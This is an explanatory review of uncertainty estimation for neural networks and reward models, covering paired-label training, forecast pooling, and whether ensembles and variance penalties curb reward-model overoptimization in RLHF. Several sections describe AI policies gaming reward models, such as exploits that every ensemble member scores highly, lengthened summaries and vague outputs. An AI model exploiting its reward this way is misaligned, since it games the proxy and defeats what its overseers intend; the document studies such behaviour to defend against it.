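Their method needs two independent answers to each training question, such as labels from two people. The network learns to predict the first answer and then the second, with the first in view. They compare this to a student who peeks at a neighbour's paper, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the network gives to answer $y$, and let $p(y\mid y)$ be the probability it gives to $y$ after seeing that someone else answered $y$. The estimated variance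 is

$$V(y)=p(y)\,\bigl[\,p(y\mid y)-p(y)\,\bigr]$$

For the fair coin, seeing one head doesn't change the probability of a second, so $V$ is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5), or 0. For the other coin, one head makes a second certain, so $V$ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, which is exactly how far the prediction of 50% is from the true probability of 0% or 100%. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions of pairs are calibrated, $V$ equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. Training on pairs with the ordinary log loss pushes the network towards this calibration. The argument about single labels no longer applies, because the network learns from two labels at a time.

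They tested this on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, which gave a good estimate of the true probabilities. A harder version scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes. The table compares each method's estimate of the squared gap with the actual squared gap.

| Method (Johnson and colleagues) | Ordinary: estimated | Ordinary: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
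|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before, because they had all failed to learn the same things. The network trained on pairs estimated its error much more accurately. It had no advantage in data, since the other methods trained on the same labels as separate examples. This is the strongest evidence so far against Steiner's decision to rank ensembles first.

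However, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and the guarantee holds only on average over inputs of that kind, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar situations. Johnson and colleagues also trained a small transformer to make true statements about the digits of pi. Their confidence measure filtered out false statements better than several standard ones. The measure should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more, usually when the model produced garbled text unlike its training data.

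*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from two answers to any number. Its example is a network that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scan itself may be ambiguous, or the network may be lumping together clear cases of both kinds. Second opinions from other doctors distinguish these possibilities. With enough opinions per scan, the method recovers the full spread of true probabilities among scans that get the same prediction. For some measures of uncertainty, two opinions are enough. The method can also test the error bars of an existing ensemble or Bayesian network.

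The main limitation is that many outcomes happen only once. Nobody can rerun a patient's illness, for example. Judgements are easier to repeat, so the method could suit a model of human values trained on people's ratings. The method would then measure how well the network predicts those ratings. If the raters share a mistake, their answers will agree and the error bar will be small.

Steiner had similarly suggested that a network could learn to predict how much its estimate would change with more data, which would get around the problem with single labels. Steiner did not know whether anyone could do this without bias. The formula for $V$ does it when the new data is another answer to the same question. Steiner's version would also count what the network could learn from other questions. That would matter for questions that nobody can ask twice, but the proof for pairs does not cover this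 broader version.

Steiner wrote that higher-order models had "unexplored potential". The evidential networks that prompted the remark have performed poorly under closer study. Training on repeated answers has done much better, though so far mainly on small problems and familiar kinds of data.

### Forecasting with several language models

Steiner answered a reader's question about forecasting with what he called wild guesses. He thought people had probably already fine-tuned models on events that happened after the models' training data ended, and corrected the models' calibration. But he guessed that too few were combining different language models, or gathering answers from many prompts and tuning how those answers were combined.

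Combining forecasts has a good mathematical justification. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 90%, another gives it 50%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts, as it always is when forecasts are averaged this way. Averaging therefore helps most when the models disagree, which favours combining different models over querying one model repeatedly.

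The forecasting system of Halawi and colleagues, which the reader had linked, averaged several answers, but they all came from versions of GPT-4. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues tried something closer to Steiner's suggestion, pooling forecasts from twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the pooled forecasts and those of a crowd of 925 people, but with so few questions they could easily have missed a real difference. The models also leaned towards "yes", with average probabilities above 50% even though the outcomes were split almost evenly. Averaging cannot remove a bias that the models share, but a combining rule tuned on past questions, as Steiner proposed, could correct for it.

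## Whether uncertainty estimates would stop an AI from overoptimizing a model of human values

Even if a reward model has usable error bars, the AI will still search for answers that score well, so the developer must decide how the error bars should affect the score. Steiner's review ends with the view that the error bars in this literature leave out the uncertainty that matters most for human values, while another view is that simple caution is enough.

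### Treating uncertain rewards as bad

In the essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the researcher Beren Millidge mainly argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's grasp of what people value should hold up in new situations at least as well as its other abilities. One supporting argument is that an AI judging outcomes can just assume that anything it is unsure about is bad, whereas an AI trying to achieve something in an unpredictable world has to explore and to guard against uncertainty in precisely the right way. This assumption rules out some good options, but Millidge thinks the caution is sensible because nobody wants a powerful AI to explore too far in the space of values.

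Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, had already tested a rule of this kind. They trained $k$ reward models and scored each answer by

$$R=\bar R-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the score from model $i$, $\bar R$ is the average score, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the rule penalizes the variance. They also tried the plain average and the lowest score.

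To detect overoptimization, researchers need to know the true score of each answer, and asking people about every answer would be expensive. Coste and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. In some runs they flipped 25% of the preferences to match the approximate rate at which human raters disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data in different orders and with different random starting values in the final layer.

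The first test was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward models pick one. With *n* as high as 12,500 and a quarter of the preference labels flipped, ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization in these runs, but taking the lowest score or penalizing variance did not.

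Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, was a harder test. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, which discourages the language model from drifting from its original behaviour, stopped it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance considerably. With flipped preferences, the variance among the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the AI optimized their plain average, but rose only about 20% under the variance penalty. So the AI does move towards answers the reward models disagree on when nothing discourages it, and the variance penalty works as intended.

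In a footnote, Steiner suggests that a predictor of ordinary behaviour, used somewhat like the KL penalty, could keep an AI within a system's domain of validity. Steiner warns that this has significant drawbacks and can fail when capabilities generalize at different rates.

### Mistakes that every model shares

The variance penalty works only if the reward models disagree about bad answers. In an example with three reward models, three candidate answers and a $\lambda$ of 1, the third answer is an exploit, meaning a bad answer that all three models score highly.

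| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| Disputed | 1, 3, 5 | 3.00 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Exploit | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

The penalty correctly ranks the modest answer above the disputed one. But the exploit has no variance, so it receives no penalty and ranks first under all three rules. Millidge's essay concedes that reward models may have weaknesses of this general kind. An AI could find them if developers train it directly against the reward model without restraint, especially if the AI is much more powerful than the reward model.

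Adding more models helps only up to a point. If each model's error has variance $s^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $r$, then the average of $M$ models has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

If $s^2$ is 1 and $r$ is 0.5, five models reduce the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and a hundred reduce it to 0.505. Adding more models can't reduce it below $r s^2$, which is 0.5.

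In *Helping or Herding?*, which appeared within days of Steiner's review, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much reward models have in common. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. People provided the preferences for the first two tasks.

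The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but gave different scores to answers that one of them had picked as the best of many. Models with the same pretraining as the one that picked the answers partly shared its overestimates, while models with different pretraining rated the same answers much lower. Ensembles with varied pretraining therefore did better. On Reddit summaries, the largest models' choices beat the original language model's summaries 90% of the time when the ensemble varied in pretraining, 87.3% when it varied only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. An even larger reward model judged these comparisons. Reinforcement learning also overoptimized least often with ensembles that varied in pretraining.

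But the ensembles did not eliminate overoptimization. Only about 8% of the assistant's answers in the preference data were in list format, and training against the ensemble raised this to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The models in each ensemble all gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem.

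Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles express uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but express too little far from the training data. Optimization can push answers into regions where every model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The researchers suspect that dropout and epinets have the same weakness.

Their results also weaken the case for the variance penalty. The plain average usually did about as well as the more cautious rules, which suggests that most of the benefit came from averaging out errors and little from measuring uncertainty. The contrast with Coste and colleagues may come from the training data. In the earlier study, the model that supplied the preferences was right by definition and the flips were random, so the preferences had none of the systematic mistakes that human raters make.

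### Reward-model uncertainty since 2025

Later work has improved the mathematics behind the cautious view but added few harder tests. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did test a cautious method with real reinforcement learning. Their method keeps the AI closer to its original behaviour on answers whose rewards are more uncertain. In a toy problem with three options, this cut the chance of doing worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. They then trained 80 cautious and 80 ordinary versions for each pairing of language model and reward model, and the cautious versions' true rewards varied less.

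Their theory assumes that reward errors average to zero and are independent from one answer to another. A shared bias toward long answers breaks both assumptions. In some of the experiments, the reward model gave a range of scores and the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of that range, which ruled out systematic error. The method also offers no protection against the exploit in the table, because the three models agree about it completely and the variance is therefore zero.

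Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, deal with shared errors directly. In the simplest case, the expected disagreement among $M$ models, measured by the variance of their scores, is

$$s^2(1-r)\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

The disagreement and the error variance of the average add up to exactly $s^2$. With five models and an $s^2$ of 1, uncorrelated errors give a disagreement of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2. If the correlation is 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08 and the error variance rises to 0.92. So for models of a given accuracy, disagreement is lowest when their average is least reliable.

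A developer who sees little disagreement between models cannot tell whether they are accurate or share a mistake. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases. If every model scores an answer 4, its true quality could be 4 with no error, or 1 with a shared error of 3, so the developer needs some outside measure of quality.

They also measured correlations among real reward models and found that a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent models. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because errors in the model used to measure quality look like errors shared by the whole panel.

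Afrin and Shihab's main test used mild optimization, with reward models choosing among at most 32 answers to school maths problems. Panels of five models picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single models did, but no cautious rule clearly beat the plain average of the panel's scores. They also trained a language model with DPO, but they used only three random seeds, and the results were too uncertain to show a benefit or rule one out. Stronger optimization would matter because their upper limit on how far the chosen answer's score can exceed its quality grows with the number of candidates. If the average score has an error variance of 0.5 and the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the limit is about 1.9 for 32 candidates and 3.1 for 12,500.

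*RewardUQ* (2026) compares the error bars that reward models get from two kinds of ensemble, a form of dropout, and a Bayesian calculation restricted to the final layer. No method was consistently best, though the Bayesian one did best in most settings. The size of the underlying language model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. It is therefore unclear whether Steiner's ranking, which puts ensembles first, holds for reward models. The researchers deliberately did not train an AI against any of the reward models, so the comparison does not show whether better error bars would reduce overoptimization.

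Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer theory without experiments. They replace the single score with a distribution over rewards, and derive the cautious score

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where $r$ now stands for the reward. When $\beta$ is very large this is the average, and when $\beta$ is close to zero it is the lowest score. If the distribution is normal, it is exactly the variance penalty, with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. A $\lambda$ of 1 corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.5, and the formula then gives the disputed answer 1.54. The variance penalty had given it 0.33, which is lower than any of the three models' own scores. The exploit still gets 4. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble: with five models, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of its true value.

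The formula is cautious because Hahami and colleagues assume an adversary who shifts the distribution towards low rewards and is penalized for doing so. They also give a Bayesian derivation without the adversary, in which uncertainty raises the score and the disputed answer gets 4.46. So Millidge's advice to assume the worst is a choice about risk and does not follow from uncertainty alone. Steiner had similarly said in *Reducing Goodhart* that ordinary Bayesian averaging gave no reason for extra caution.

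### Doubt about the training procedure

Beyond the problem of shared mistakes, Steiner objects to the usual picture, in which a right answer exists and uncertainty is the expected distance from it. Networks learn aleatoric uncertainty from labelled outcomes, but nobody has ground-truth labels for human values. Epistemic uncertainty is closer to what Steiner wants. But researchers' measures of it shrink whenever training leads many models to the same answer, and they leave out doubt about whether that training was the right way to teach the concept.

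Steiner's example is a "dog vector", a direction in a network's internal numbers that corresponds to "dog". Developers could train a dozen networks, use data about dogs to find this direction in each, put the results on a common scale, and treat the spread among them as the uncertainty about dogs. Steiner points out that this spread leaves out each network's own uncertainty about dogs and covers only the differences that appear under one method of finding the direction. For instance, if every photograph in the data shows a dog on grass, all twelve directions may partly represent "grass", and the spread will still be small.

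Steiner suggests thinking of training as communication. The developers try to tell the AI something through their choice of data and architecture, and the AI should be unsure how to interpret it. Suppose a parent points at a spaniel and says "dog" to a child who has never heard the word. The parent could mean spaniels, all dogs or all pets. Pointing at a thousand more spaniels would make the child very confident that the word applies to spaniels, but wouldn't show which of these meanings the parent intended.

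Human values raise the same problem. Developers could ask raters which answer they prefer now, or which they would endorse after a week's thought. If an ensemble is trained on answers to the first question, its members might agree perfectly, and more labels would make it more confident, but the AI would have no way to learn that the developers cared about the second question.

### Uncertainty in learned representations

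In an added note, Steiner says his review neglects the sub-field that studies representations, the lists of numbers into which a pretrained network turns its inputs. Developers reuse these representations for their own tasks, usually without error bars. If an input's representation is unreliable, more labels for the new task may not help. Researchers therefore try to predict from the representation how accurate results on later tasks will be for that input. One method checks how common similar representations were in the training data and how consistent the neighbouring ones are. Its estimates often correlate strongly with accuracy on later tasks.

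This work fills part of the gap by putting error bars on a network's internal quantities, which could warn that the network represents some situation badly. But these error bars usually apply to an input as a whole, while Steiner wanted to know where a particular concept stops applying. A network might represent a robot dog reliably even if people disagree about whether it counts as a dog. Researchers also judge these estimates by performance on tasks with known answers, which brings back the problem that human values lack labels.

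### How far shared errors support Steiner

The shared-error results support Steiner's point about training procedures. When Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining, they found disagreement among reward models that they could not see when they varied only the fine-tuning, so the measured uncertainty depended on how much of the procedure they varied. Their variations were also small, since every reward model for a given task had the same basic design and was trained on the same labelled data. They measured less overoptimization with an evaluator trained on that data than with one that had never seen it.

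The claim that human values have no ground truth has much weaker support. Doubling a summary's length and dropping its numbers are ordinary errors that a group of models happened to share. Anyone can see these errors, and developers could correct them with more labels.

Afrin and Shihab provide a little evidence on cases that are harder to check. They compared two models that could each serve as an outside measure of quality. The models' rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no one could look up the right answer. Steiner would expect this disagreement, but it may instead be because one or both models were bad judges.

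A defender of caution could answer Steiner by proposing an ensemble of models trained in many ways, with different raters, questions and network designs, and penalizing disagreement among them. This would probably catch more exploits. But someone would still have to decide which training procedures to include and how to weight them, and they couldn't use labels to decide if it's unclear what the labels mean.

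Steiner tentatively proposes designing a game that rewards an AI for finding diverse interpretations of human concepts, so that the standard kinds of uncertainty within the game would capture the uncertainty people want the AI to have. Steiner gives no rules for the game and writes of the uncertainty about human values it should produce, "I don't even know what I want from it yet!" One version might reward several networks for agreeing on every labelled example while disagreeing as much as possible elsewhere. Without further limits, one network could learn to apply "dog" to dogs on weekdays and cats at weekends, and an AI that treated every such interpretation as plausible would be uncertain about almost everything. The designers would have to specify which interpretations are reasonable, and Steiner doesn't say which are.
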